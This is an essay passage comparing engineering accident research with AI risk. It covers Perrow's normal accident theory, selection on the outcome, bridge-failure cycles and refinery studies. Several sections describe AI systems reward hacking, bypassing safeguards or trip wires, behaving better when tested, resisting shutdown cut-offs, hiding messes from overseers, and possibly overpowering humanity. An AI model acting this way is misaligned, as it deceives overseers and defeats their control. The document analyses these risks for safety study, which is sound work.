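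Selection on the outcome would remain a problem even if investigators had no biases. Chernov, Sornette and colleagues (2022), in *Causes of Failures in Intra-Organizational Risk Transmission*, report that one cause occurred in 18 of the 20 disasters they studied, including the Great Chinese Famine, Challenger and the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Whether that cause is a good warning sign depends on how common it is in organisations that come to no harm.

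Suppose one project in 100 ends in disaster, and investigators find schedule pressure in 90 per cent of the disasters. Then 10,000 projects will include 9,900 safe ones and 100 disasters, 90 of them under schedule pressure. The table gives the results for two guesses about how many of the safe projects were also under schedule pressure.

| | Pressure in 60% of safe projects | Pressure in 10% of safe projects |
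|---|---|---|
| Safe projects under pressure | 5,940 | 990 |
| Risk for a project under pressure | 90 in 6,030, or 1.5% | 90 in 1,080, or 8.3% |
| Risk for a project without pressure | 10 in 3,970, or 0.25% | 10 in 8,920, or 0.11% |

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the same result. The new odds of disaster equal the old odds multiplied by a ratio, which is the share of disasters that have the pattern divided by the share of safe projects that have it. The old odds here are 1 to 99. The ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, in the first case and 90/10, or 9, in the second. Someone who studies only disasters can learn the 90 but not the 60 or the 10, so they can't calculate the ratio.

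In the first case, a manager who finds schedule pressure learns almost nothing, because the risk rises only from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent. Finding no pressure is more informative, because the risk falls to a quarter of the average. So the absence of a pattern can give some reassurance even when its presence is a poor warning of failure.

Several weak patterns together might give a better warning than any one alone. Five patterns that each multiplied the odds by 1.5 would raise a 1 per cent risk to about 7 per cent if they were independent. They probably aren't, because a company in a hurry is also likely to shorten its tests and discourage bad news. Finding all three of these signs therefore raises the estimated risk much less than finding three unrelated ones would.

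People who compile such lists are often open about how they chose their cases. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2024), Tkeshelashvili explains that *Navigating AI Compliance* includes some of its cases because they are well documented and familiar. Barkett and colleagues also chose their cases for the quality of the records, and they state that the cases show how the dynamics work, "not how often they end in failure". The critics would add that failures leave better records than successes, so choosing well-documented cases also favors failures.

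### Whether any accident could prove Perrow wrong

A theory can fit every accident because nothing would count against it. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, looked for this weakness in Perrow's theory and found two assumptions that protect it from disproof. One is that a clean safety record is not evidence against the theory. If a complex, tightly coupled plant runs for fifty years without a normal accident, a supporter can always reply that the accident is still to come.

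This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because it applies to any claim about rare events. If Perrow's theory implied one serious normal accident per 1,000 reactor-years, then 5,000 years without one would count heavily against it, because the chance of that would be less than 1 per cent. The main problem is that Perrow's definitions of complexity and tight coupling do not yield a rate to test.

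The other assumption concerns the boundary of the system. An analyst can usually make an accident count as normal, or not, by choosing what the system includes. At Three Mile Island, an analyst who looked only at the relief valve would see one broken part, while one who looked at the whole plant would see several faults interacting. If the system also included the manufacturer, where staff had passed around a memo about the same kind of valve failure, the accident would look more like a company's failure to pass on a warning. The obvious remedy is to set the boundary before looking at the accident record, but Perrow did not do this consistently.

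Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory covers very few accidents and that its concepts are poorly defined. Leveson and colleagues extend this complaint to the research on high-reliability organisations. Hopkins adds that later attempts to bring in power and group interests replaced the theory instead of expanding it. The broader versions fit more accidents, which also makes them harder to test.

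Silvast and Kelman would still teach Perrow's theory to people who design and run technology. They argue that even if it is a truism, society does not behave as if it were true. Their argument is a fair reason to keep some distance between a reactor and a city, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of two reactors, or two software systems, is more likely to fail.

### Accidents that nobody had reason to expect

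Hindsight can also make people see a missed warning where there was none. In *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2019), John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, uses the term "epistemic accident" for a failure caused by a false belief built into a design, when experts had good grounds for that belief at the time. He argues that no amount of care can rule such accidents out. Engineers can control only a limited number of conditions in a test, and they have to decide in advance which ones matter. If they choose wrongly, the test may overlook the same thing the design did.

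His main example, which he first analysed in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 whose fuselage failed in flight over Hawaii in 1988. A particular combination of manufacturing imperfections, rivet layout and salty sea air had weakened the aluminium in a way the designers did not expect. They had never tested that combination, even in the safety tests they performed for the regulator, so the tests could not reveal their mistake.

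Downer thinks the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 was at least partly of this kind. The plant's flood defences worked as designed, but the designers had underestimated how large a tsunami could be, because the seismologists of their day had underestimated the possible earthquakes. The regulators' models contained the same error. He acknowledges that the science had arguably advanced by 2011, in which case the operators might have been expected to reconsider the risk. He also reads Challenger differently, arguing that parts of a complex machine depart from predictions all the time, so the engineers could not have known in advance which departure was dangerous.

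People who run hazardous plants have a reason to favor this argument, since nobody can blame them for what nobody could have known. *Thinking the unthinkable*, a paper on industrial accidents, makes this point about "black swans", extreme events that nobody could foresee. It cites several studies of the chemical industry that reject the idea and blame companies' poor risk management. But those researchers also knew how each case had ended. To decide between them and Downer, somebody has to judge what experts could reasonably have known before an accident, which Fischhoff's students did badly.

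Downer's theory is more hopeful than Perrow's about learning from accidents. The exact combination of faults at Three Mile Island may never occur again, so engineers can learn little new from it about valves or lights. But an epistemic accident reveals a specific false belief that engineers can correct. Downer attributes much of the safety of modern airliners to such learning over tens of millions of flights. It worked because manufacturers kept building very similar aircraft, so the lessons of one crash still applied to the next design.

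This limits how much people can learn about one technology from the failure patterns of another. Flight 243 provided a precise lesson about aluminium that a software engineer can't use. The more general lesson, that tests can share a design's assumptions, applies to almost every technology but doesn't identify which assumption is wrong. A new technology also starts without the long history that made airliners safe.

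### Three lists of patterns

Defenders of the patterns have a good reply to part of this criticism. If researchers who study different cases for different purposes find the same features, the quirks of one investigator or manual cannot easily explain the agreement.

The first list comes from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which draws twelve lessons from 14 studies of health and environmental hazards, including asbestos. The agency reprinted the lessons in a second volume in 2013. The second list is by Dmitry Chernov and Didier Sornette of ETH Zurich, who studied 25 cases, including the Bhopal gas leak and the collapse of Barings Bank, and identified 30 reasons why people hide risks or fail to report them. Tkeshelashvili and Saade wrote the third list with AI in mind, for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They studied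 eleven failures to meet safety, legal or ethical standards, including the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, the fraud at the blood-testing company Theranos and the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.

| Feature | European Environment Agency | Chernov and Sornette | Tkeshelashvili and Saade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators too close to industry | Keep regulators independent of interested parties | Cosy relationships between officials and companies | The aviation regulator left too much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing |
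| Knowledge that does not reach decisions | Reduce institutional obstacles to learning and action | Long chains of communication and a "no bad news" culture | Managers disregarded engineers' warnings before Challenger |
| Tests that miss real conditions | Account for real-world conditions in regulatory appraisal | No close match | Inadequate testing at Theranos, Boeing and CrowdStrike |
| Past success taken as proof of safety | No close match | Habituation, because nothing has gone wrong before | Earlier updates had made CrowdStrike confident in its checks |
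| Hurry and commercial pressure | No close match | A permanent "rush work" culture and short-term targets | Theranos and Boeing put speed and market position first |

All three lists contain the first two features. Schedule pressure, which Vaughan's followers put near the centre of their account, is not among the agency's twelve lessons. This may be because those lessons are addressed mainly to public authorities, which can be slow to act even when they are under no pressure to hurry.

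Some of the similarities between accidents are detailed. In 2009 a turbine at Russia's Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric station broke loose and flooded the turbine hall, killing 75 workers. Chernov reports that one cause was vibration, which had slowly weakened the bolts. The same fault had caused an accident at another Soviet station in 1983, but the ministry did not circulate the news widely, and staff went on treating the vibration as normal. Chernobyl's operators had not heard about the earlier accident at Leningrad either. But both stations inherited the habits of Soviet ministries, so the similarity is less striking than a match between two countries would be.

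Chernov also recalls a conversation from 2007, two years before the accident. A senior manager at the company that owned the station told him that head office had set up separate information channels because station managers preferred to send reassuring reports. If he remembers this correctly, someone at the company had recognised the pattern before the disaster. But Chernov published the story after the accident, and the Nixon study is a reason to be careful with such memories.

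### How independent the lists are

Critics can reply that the lists agree because they share cases and sources. Three of Tkeshelashvili and Saade's eleven cases (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Challenger) are also in Chernov and Sornette's collection, and Lehman Brothers overlaps with their chapter on the subprime mortgage crisis. Both pairs cite Perrow and the political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied accidents with nuclear weapons. The lists by Barkett and colleagues and by Kroll and colleagues rely on several of the same disasters. Two of Kroll and colleagues' six lessons, "permanent rush" and "no bad news", are almost the same as headings in Chernov's thesis from eleven years earlier, which looks more like borrowing than independent discovery.

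A list of 30 broad causes will also overlap with nearly any other list of what goes wrong in organisations, partly because it is so long.

The European Environment Agency's list is the most independent of the three, since its cases are almost entirely different. Its agreement with the others is therefore stronger evidence, though more so for some features than for others. The agency asked its authors to find the dates of early warnings and analyse how people had used or not used them, so it is hardly surprising that they found warnings nobody had acted on. The need for independent regulators is a stronger finding, because the instructions did not prompt it in the same way and it appears in chemicals, banking and aviation.

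Agreement among the three lists does not correct for selection on the outcome, because all three come mainly from failures. Regulators, for example, may be close to industry in many fields where nothing has gone badly wrong.

The European Environment Agency recognised that its first volume consisted mostly of "false negatives", real hazards that authorities failed to act on. It added an analysis of "false positives", in which governments acted on a danger that turned out not to exist, and found few of them. But neither group includes groundless warnings that officials ignored, and one would have to count those to learn how often ignored warnings prove correct.

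### Evidence that comes after the failure

Barkett and colleagues concede a good deal to the critics. They write that the full record for their framework "only ever exists after the failure it predicts", because people caught up in the process cannot see the small decisions building up until a disaster exposes them. A framework with that limitation can explain failures well without giving any usable warning.

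The history of Challenger suggests that the problem of hindsight is somewhat less serious than it appears, because much of Vaughan's evidence was already in NASA's files before the launch. An evaluator with access to a company's release reviews could read the same kind of evidence while projects were still running. The evaluator would not know which anomalies mattered, as is true for anyone trying to use the patterns for prediction. Most of the projects would probably turn out to be safe, so the evaluator would also collect the data on safe projects that disaster studies leave out.

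## The view that AI is too different for the comparison to hold

Some researchers expect AI systems to fail in ways that reactors and aircraft never have. If they are right, even good records of safe and unsafe projects would be of little use for AI. These researchers base their predictions on how an AI system learns instead of on the accident record.

### Four claimed differences

Developers train an AI model instead of designing it part by part. They choose examples and a way of scoring the results, and a training program adjusts billions of numbers until the scores improve. Nobody wrote the part of a language model that determines how it answers a question, whereas an engineer can explain why an RBMK reactor's control rods had graphite on them. *Organizational Risks*, part of a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, contrasts AI with nuclear engineering, which has well-established physics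 behind it. It describes an accident at OpenAI in which researchers cleaning up their code flipped the sign of the reward used to train a model. They wanted uplifting answers, but overnight the model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text.

AI systems can also pursue goals. Unlike a faulty valve, an AI agent tries different ways to get whatever its training rewarded, and one of them may involve bypassing a safeguard. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) suggested planting "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved agent would leave alone, but warned that a very capable agent might recognise them and do less obvious damage elsewhere.

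Identical copies of an AI model can run in many places at once, so an input that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too. Aircraft of one type share design flaws, but they wear out and meet bad weather separately. A leak of a model's files is also hard to reverse, because anyone who has the files can copy them and pass them on.

The last difference is that the decisive failure may allow no second try. Engineers normally learn from disasters, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody would be left to learn from this one. "It" is superintelligence, an AI smarter and more capable than humans. According to *Book Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the thesis applies only to a superintelligence that people build with methods similar to today's, in a world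 much like the present one.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares take from engineering

Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless draw heavily on older technologies. Yudkowsky's essay *Irretrievability* (2026) begins with Viking 1, a NASA lander that had worked on Mars for six years when engineers sent it a software update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the program that aimed the antenna, so the lander could not receive another update to correct the mistake.

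NASA lost the Mars Observer spacecraft three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the chemistry well, but no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months of leakage in zero gravity.

Yudkowsky uses these cases to show that a test can leave out the condition that matters. Researchers can learn only from experiments that people survive, so they have to test their safety methods on AI systems too weak to kill everyone. A weak system that reasons well will see that it could not win a fight with humanity, which gives it a reason to behave that a much stronger system may not have. Yudkowsky compares such tests to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

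Readers of the essay raised several objections. One pointed out that more care before the update could have saved Viking 1. Another responded to Yudkowsky's example of the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that failed to stop the German invasion of 1940, by noting that Germany won even though it, like France, had only one try. Having one try makes failure more serious but doesn't show that it is likely. The essay's main examples are all failures, although NASA has repaired other distant spacecraft by radio, including Voyager 1 in 2024.

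According to a further comment, success with the first superintelligent system would not end the danger, which makes the problem look harder. If each new system carried an independent 1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would reach about half after 69 systems. If the series never ended, a disaster would eventually be certain even if each system's chance fell in proportion to 1/n (a half, a third, a quarter and so on).

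The main dispute is about how much people can learn from weaker AI systems. One reader quoted other AI safety researchers' earlier replies to Yudkowsky. Paul Christiano expected people to learn a lot about alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers intend) from trial and error. Sam Marks suggested that AI systems might try to deceive people before becoming good at it. Yudkowsky accepts that we can learn something from weaker systems, but doubts that it will be enough. The answer depends on how similar weaker and stronger systems turn out to be, which we can't learn from lost spacecraft.

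The book's online supplement, *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, describes how the physicist Enrico Fermi successfully started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, under the stands of a university stadium in Chicago, with no containment building. He correctly predicted which movement of a control rod would make the radioactivity climb without levelling off. It then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold, before he shut the reactor down. Each round of fission was producing 100.06 per cent as many neutrons as the one before, and roughly another 0.65 percentage points would have made the reaction uncontrollable. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the good outcome to Fermi's understanding, which they contrast with "safety theater", meaning inspectors and rulebooks that look reassuring. They think nobody understands AI nearly as well as Fermi understood the chain reaction.

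Understanding matters, but Chernobyl shows that it isn't enough. The RBMK's chief design engineer knew about the rod fault three years before the explosion and did not correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge that Fermi could have been wrong. Castle Bravo, a later American bomb test, had three times the expected yield because its designers wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

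A Lawfare review of the book lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The record of engineering disasters is mostly relevant to the third question, because it describes how people respond to partial failures.

### Predicting failure from how a system learns

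Amodei and colleagues asked how ordinary machine learning could cause harm its designers did not intend. They avoided scenarios about superintelligence, which they thought could make the discussion needlessly speculative, and named five problems. A designer may choose an objective that ignores side effects, or one that the system can satisfy by a trick. Checking the real objective often may be impractical. The system may do damage while experimenting, or meet conditions unlike those in its training.

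"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, illustrates each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The older cases in the table are looser comparisons, and in most of them people did what Amodei and colleagues expected a machine to do.

| Problem | The cleaning robot | A similar older case |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster | An update to protect Viking 1's battery disabled its antenna |
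| Reward hacking | Shuts off its vision so that it sees no mess | Risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank changed a model's assumptions after it revealed a weakness |
| Oversight too costly to do often | Can rarely ask people whether an item is rubbish | NASA's top launch review spent ten minutes on the boosters |
| Unsafe exploration | Tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | Operators at Chernobyl ran an experiment on a working reactor |
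| Changed conditions | Uses office methods on a factory floor | The Airbus at Warsaw landed on a runway so wet that its wheels did not turn |

Reward hacking means earning a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. Amodei and colleagues gave several reasons to expect it. A robot can't observe whether an office is clean, only what its camera shows, so the designer has to reward an imperfect measure of cleanliness. A measure that normally tracks success may also stop tracking it once a system is optimized to raise it, which economists call Goodhart's law. If a designer noticed that good cleaning used a lot of bleach and rewarded bleach use, the robot might pour bleach down the drain.

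"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicted that reward hacking would become more common as AI agents and their environments grew more complex, because a more capable agent has more strategies available and so more chances to find a loophole. In one of its examples, researchers used an evolutionary program to design a circuit that kept time, and the program instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

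This is a good prediction of how systems will fail because Amodei and colleagues made it in advance, gave a mechanism, and were specific enough that later experience could have contradicted it. Perrow's grid does not cover a system that switches off its own camera. But the paper does little to explain why a company would release a system after seeing it cheat. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real cases and looks for aspects that such frameworks overlook.

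The two kinds of theory are compatible. Williams and Yampolskiy include both the five problems and Perrow's theory in their guide. They note that to avoid side effects, an agent needs information about the value of everything around it, including things its reward leaves out. An engineer could use the five problems to ask what a model might do wrong, and Perrow's concept of coupling to ask how far the damage would spread.

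### The case for treating AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think familiar methods can handle most of AI's risks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that the right comparison for AI accidents is nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build the weapons, but nuclear power had no equivalent race because an accident mostly harms the country where it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from this argument.

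They describe the race between companies to cut corners on safety as an old problem with known remedies. Steamboats, mines, meatpacking and early aviation all went through such a race, and each ended once regulation made companies bear the cost of poor safety. They report that among self-driving car companies, the careful Waymo did better, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit failed partly because of their safety records.

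Four companies, including Tesla, make a small sample, and a car crash is unusually easy to trace to the car's maker. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media, where it is hard to prove what caused a harm and regulators have been slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media.

To prevent accidents, they recommend borrowing from established engineering. A system should enter a safe state when it malfunctions, stop automatically when it crosses a set limit, have access only to what it needs for its task, and act in ways people can reverse.

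"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could show this. The term doesn't imply that the risk is small. An asteroid provides an example. In early 2025, astronomers gave it a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but further measurements effectively ruled out an impact.

Narayanan and Kapoor are doubtful mainly because organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at lesser tasks. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would soon be sent back for repair. This is almost the reverse of Yudkowsky's argument about the ten dollars, and both arguments depend on whether good behaviour carries over from low stakes to higher ones. Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case for a robot that takes orders too literally, because its failures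 would be easy to see, but their argument is weaker for a system that hides what it would do. They regard deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internals. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including the claim that control is enough even if AI systems are not aligned.

In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is abnormal because it develops abilities that even its developers do not expect. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, notes that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt new technology, which happens slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they do not expect the transition to be smooth by default, but they still prefer strengthening hospitals, power grids and other likely targets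 to restricting what AI companies may release.

Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is "a completely novel or alien technology" for which people must reinvent safety. Their six lessons concern incentives, haste and the handling of bad news, so an investigator can apply them without knowing how a model works inside. This is a sound defence of the lessons, but they decline to discuss hypothetical future inventions, so they do not answer the argument that people might get only one try with such an invention.

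### Precedents from conquest and disease

People who fear superintelligence also use history. The economist James Miller's essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026), written with extensive help from AI, gives precedents for thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong. The precedents include Hernán Cortés, who overthrew the much larger Aztec Empire with a small force and local allies; the East India Company, which began as a trading firm and ended up governing much of India; and cancer cells, which redirect the body's blood supply and evade its immune system without intending to.

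In most of these cases, one party overpowered another, while Perrow and Vaughan studied machines and organisations that failed. Miller's cases may be better precedents for a system that pursues goals, but they depend on his assumption that superintelligence would pursue power. He also chose cases in which the stronger party won or did great harm. When a reader raised this in the comments, Miller agreed that the essay "would have been stronger if it included successful defenses". Like disaster studies, the essay leaves out the cases that would show how often the feared outcome follows.

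### Dismissing a lesson by listing differences

Differences between any two accidents are easy to find, which makes them a convenient excuse for dismissing a comparison. In *Distancing Through Differencing*, Cook and Woods describe a chemical fire that broke out during maintenance on a machine in a large high-technology factory's clean room. Safety systems detected the fire and put it out by shutting off the flow of chemicals. The organisation was effective by almost any standard, but Cook and Woods found that its managers, safety officers and workers took a narrow view of what the paper calls the precursor event. They argue that people reviewing an incident tend to dwell on differences between its setting and their own. These differences, real or imagined, let reviewers conclude that the lesson doesn't apply to them.

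Western nuclear professionals did something similar after Chernobyl when they reassured the public that no such accident could happen in their own countries. Their reactors did differ from the RBMK, but that had no bearing on whether their own managers passed on warnings.

An AI company could likewise say that a model is not a space shuttle and ignore everything Vaughan found at NASA. But someone who wants the comparison to hold can also use the idea of distancing as an excuse to dismiss every doubter. Cook and Woods explain why people exaggerate differences, but not which differences matter.

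### Whether a difference breaks the mechanism

A fairer test is to list the steps by which a pattern leads to failure and check whether the claimed difference removes or changes any of them.

Schedule pressure passes this test easily. A delay costs money now, while an accident is uncertain and may hurt somebody else, so managers start asking those who want a delay to prove that the product is dangerous. This applies to AI models as well as rocket boosters. Training probably makes the problem worse, because safety staff who lack a theory of how a model works will struggle to prove that it is dangerous, much as Thiokol's engineers struggled without test data on the effects of cold. If there really were only one try, the pressure would still exist, but the usual remedy might not work, because the older industries became safer after accidents that people survived and could learn from.

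*Organizational Risks* cites Challenger as a disaster that happened without competitive pressure. NASA had no rival, but it still had to keep to a schedule. An AI company with no competitors might also rush to please its investors.

AI's pursuit of goals is the difference that matters for unread warnings. In that pattern, a system shows a sign of trouble and people miss it or explain it away. The control rods at Ignalina behaved the same way whether or not anyone was testing them, but an AI system that recognised a test and behaved better during it would give staff no sign to ignore. If Marks is right that AI systems will deceive people clumsily at first, the pattern still applies, because staff could get used to clumsy deception that does no harm.

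A flaw can also stay hidden without any deception. *Organizational Risks* describes KataGo, a program that played Go far better than amateurs. Researchers then found a weakness that let amateurs beat it consistently. This case is closer to Downer's epistemic accidents than to failures in which nobody read a warning.

Perrow's concept of tight coupling applies to AI agents that act on live systems faster than people can follow. Running one model in many places is a separate danger. A thousand copies can fail on the same day without affecting each other, so adding slack between them would not help. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. But the danger of shared software is not unique to AI, since a CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers.

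An AI agent's goals may also weaken the safeguards against tight coupling. An automatic cut-off gives people time to step in, provided that the system doesn't resist it. A reactor has no goals that could lead it to do so, but an AI agent might resist if stopping lowered its score. Engineers would therefore have to put the cut-off where the agent could not change it.

Bainbridge's account of people as a backup for automation is mostly about human attention and skill, which are the same whatever the person is watching. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from economics. If a person has to approve every action, automation loses much of its benefit, so either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins the business.

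An AI system trained on people's approval may learn to make its work look good to the person checking it, a problem Bainbridge did not have to consider. Amodei and colleagues imagined a robot that covers up messes, or hides when people are around so that they can't tell it about new ones. Giving reviewers fewer and more interesting cases might keep them alert, but an alert reviewer can still approve bad work that looks good.

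## Whether the patterns separate systems that fail from systems that do not

The patterns described so far come mostly from accidents. It would help to know whether they distinguish dangerous older machines from safe ones before applying them to AI. Testing this requires either records of systems that stayed safe or forecasts that someone later checked, and researchers have produced surprisingly little of either.

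### Perrow's theory in American refineries

Frederick Wolf pointed out in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) that there had been very few tests of Perrow's theory since 1984. Refineries are well suited to such a test because there are many of them, they differ in design, and American law requires them to report accidental releases of hazardous substances above a set quantity. Researchers can therefore count failures at every plant, including those that had none.

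Wolf first had to measure complexity. A refinery consists of processing units joined by pipes, and staff monitor or control the flow, pressure and temperature at points along the way. Wolf estimated how many states each of these quantities could be in, and multiplied the numbers together for the whole refinery. If the flow, pressure and temperature at one point can each be low, normal or high, that point has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible states. Two such points have 729 between them, and ten have about 200 trillion. This measure is fairly close to what Perrow meant by complexity, since nobody can train operators for that many combinations.

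Wolf judged coupling by the type of process. Continuous processes counted as tightly coupled because oil flowed through without a break, so each step had to follow the last. Batch processes counted as more loosely coupled because their timing and order are more flexible.

Wolf's first sample was 36 refineries between 1992 and 1997. Sammarco's *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* reports that the refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases and more fires and explosions. This is probably the best direct evidence for Perrow's theory, because Wolf compared refineries with many accidents to refineries with few.

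Wolf's refinery study is weaker evidence for Perrow's mechanism. The index partly measures size, because the number of possible states rises with the number of units, and a big refinery has more joints and valves that can leak even if none of them affects another. Most leaks are also not the kind of accident Perrow was writing about. A release from one corroded pipe is a component failure, even in a complicated refinery. Wolf called the count of releases a measure of reliability, and Leveson and colleagues complain that both Perrow's followers and their rivals confuse reliability with safety. The two differ because a refinery could have dozens of small leaks without a disaster, or an explosion despite having hardly any leaks.

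The second study, *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002), covered 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found that a refinery's resources were related to its accidental releases (p = .01). If there were no real relationship, chance would produce one at least this strong in about one sample in a hundred. The p-value doesn't measure how much releases differed with resources, so a regulator could not use it to estimate how many extra releases to expect from a refinery that was short of money.

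Wolf concluded that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. A refinery with fewer spare staff and less spare equipment can be more tightly coupled than a neighbour with the same chemistry. This seems right, but it brings Perrow's theory much closer to the view that failure comes from organisations under pressure. Both views predict more accidents at refineries with less money, so this result can't show which is right.

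*Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, which also covers 70 refineries over those five years, adjusts for complexity and coupling and reports that workers' injury rates were related to resources too. More surprisingly, it finds that capital spending on health, safety and the environment was related to neither injuries nor releases. General slack may protect a refinery better than money set aside for safety projects. The refineries with the worst problems may also have spent the most on fixing them, which would hide any benefit.

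### Measuring complexity in software

John Sammarco, an engineer at the US government's mining safety laboratory in Pittsburgh, tried to do for computer-controlled machines what Wolf had done for refineries. Mines had begun to use driverless vehicles and computerised cutting machines, and some of these moved or started up unexpectedly. American regulators recorded 11 computer-related mining incidents between 1995 and 2001, and Australia had 71.

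Sammarco drew a system's requirements as a graph, with an arrow between two variables whenever one depended on the other, and took 15 measurements of the graph. One is the number of independent paths through it. Four variables in a simple chain have one path, but adding some branches and a loop can raise the number to five. Other measurements include the number of variables that depend on the same one and the number of inputs that control a single output.

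The test used a simulated office lighting system. Thirty-two volunteers, mostly technical staff from Sammarco's own institute, did the same tasks with a simpler and a more complex version, half starting with each version. They rated the complex version much less predictable, with median scores around 2.5 out of 5, compared with 4.4 or more for the simpler one. Five of the 15 measurements were related to how predictable, observable and usable people found the system, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.54. Sammarco discarded the answers of four volunteers who had given top marks to nearly everything, which probably made the gap look a little wider.

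This supports one step in Perrow's argument, that people struggle to understand a system whose parts affect each other in many ways. It doesn't show that an operator's confusion leads to accidents, and Sammarco states that nobody can predict outcomes from these measurements alone. People also have plenty of time to think when the fault is only that the wrong office lights are on.

Sammarco's method has one clear advantage over Perrow's grid. Known accident rates may have influenced where Perrow placed systems, but an engineer can take Sammarco's measurements from a design document, before the system has an accident record.

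### A bridge failure every thirty years

Bridge engineers have a forecast that includes a date. In 1977 Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents and noticed that some of the most famous bridge failures had occurred about thirty years apart. The forensic engineer Sean Brady summarises what went wrong in each of these failures.

| Year | Bridge | Type | What the designers had not allowed for |
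|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, Britain | Cast-iron beams with wrought-iron ties | The beams buckled sideways, and the ties added to the load |
| 1879 | Tay, Britain | Truss | The force of the wind |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Cantilever | Buckling of the parts under compression |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Suspension | Movement that wind sets up in a light, flexible deck |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Britain, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | Slight imperfections and welding stresses that made the plates buckle |

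Sibly and Walker blamed "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". They did not think these engineers had broken the rules of their day. In the first bridges of a type, some factor hardly matters. Engineers then build longer or lighter versions until whether the bridge stands depends on that factor. By then the type has a good record, and designers have forgotten what the original method assumed.

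The Tacoma Narrows Bridge is an example. In the mid-1800s John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied suspension bridges that wind had destroyed, and stiffened his own with trusses and extra stays. These worked so well that by the 1900s designers no longer worried about wind moving the deck, and they gradually left the stiffening out. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio of New York's George Washington Bridge, and each foot of its deck weighed less than a fifth as much. Several other new suspension bridges had already moved in the wind before a 42-mile-per-hour wind brought down the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

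Past success had also reassured officials about the Dee bridge. The inspector who passed it in 1846 disliked its design, and more or less admitted that he had approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to be holding up.

Sibly and Walker thought thirty years might be long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the next, but they offered the interval only as "a point for discussion". In the early 1990s Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian at Duke University, went further and suggested that the next major failure was due around 2000, most likely in a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to the towers. Engineers were building these bridges with longer spans and thinner decks, and the cables had begun to vibrate in unexpected ways.

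Petroski reported on the outcome in American Scientist (2004). No completed cable-stayed bridge had failed catastrophically. Engineers had fitted dampers to the cables, including those of the Dong Ting Lake Bridge in China, which had been swinging by as much as four feet. Petroski put forward two footbridges instead. The Passerelle Solferino in Paris closed on its opening day in 1999, and London's Millennium Bridge closed three days after it opened in June 2000, because both swayed alarmingly under crowds. People push slightly sideways with each step, and the rhythm of these pushes was close to the rhythm at which the two bridges naturally swung. As each bridge began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it sway more.

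Every earlier failure on the list was a collapse, but neither footbridge fell. Petroski was also flexible about the date. When a road bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in August 2007, he said in Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of* that 2007 "might still be in the range". Brady reports that he later ruled the collapse out because it was caused by undersized connecting plates and not by a new kind of behaviour. A cable-stayed bridge in Genoa did collapse in 2018, killing 43 people, but it had stood since 1967 and investigators pointed to corroded steel. Petroski's original forecast was wrong about both the type of bridge and the date, and he moved the next test to about 2030.

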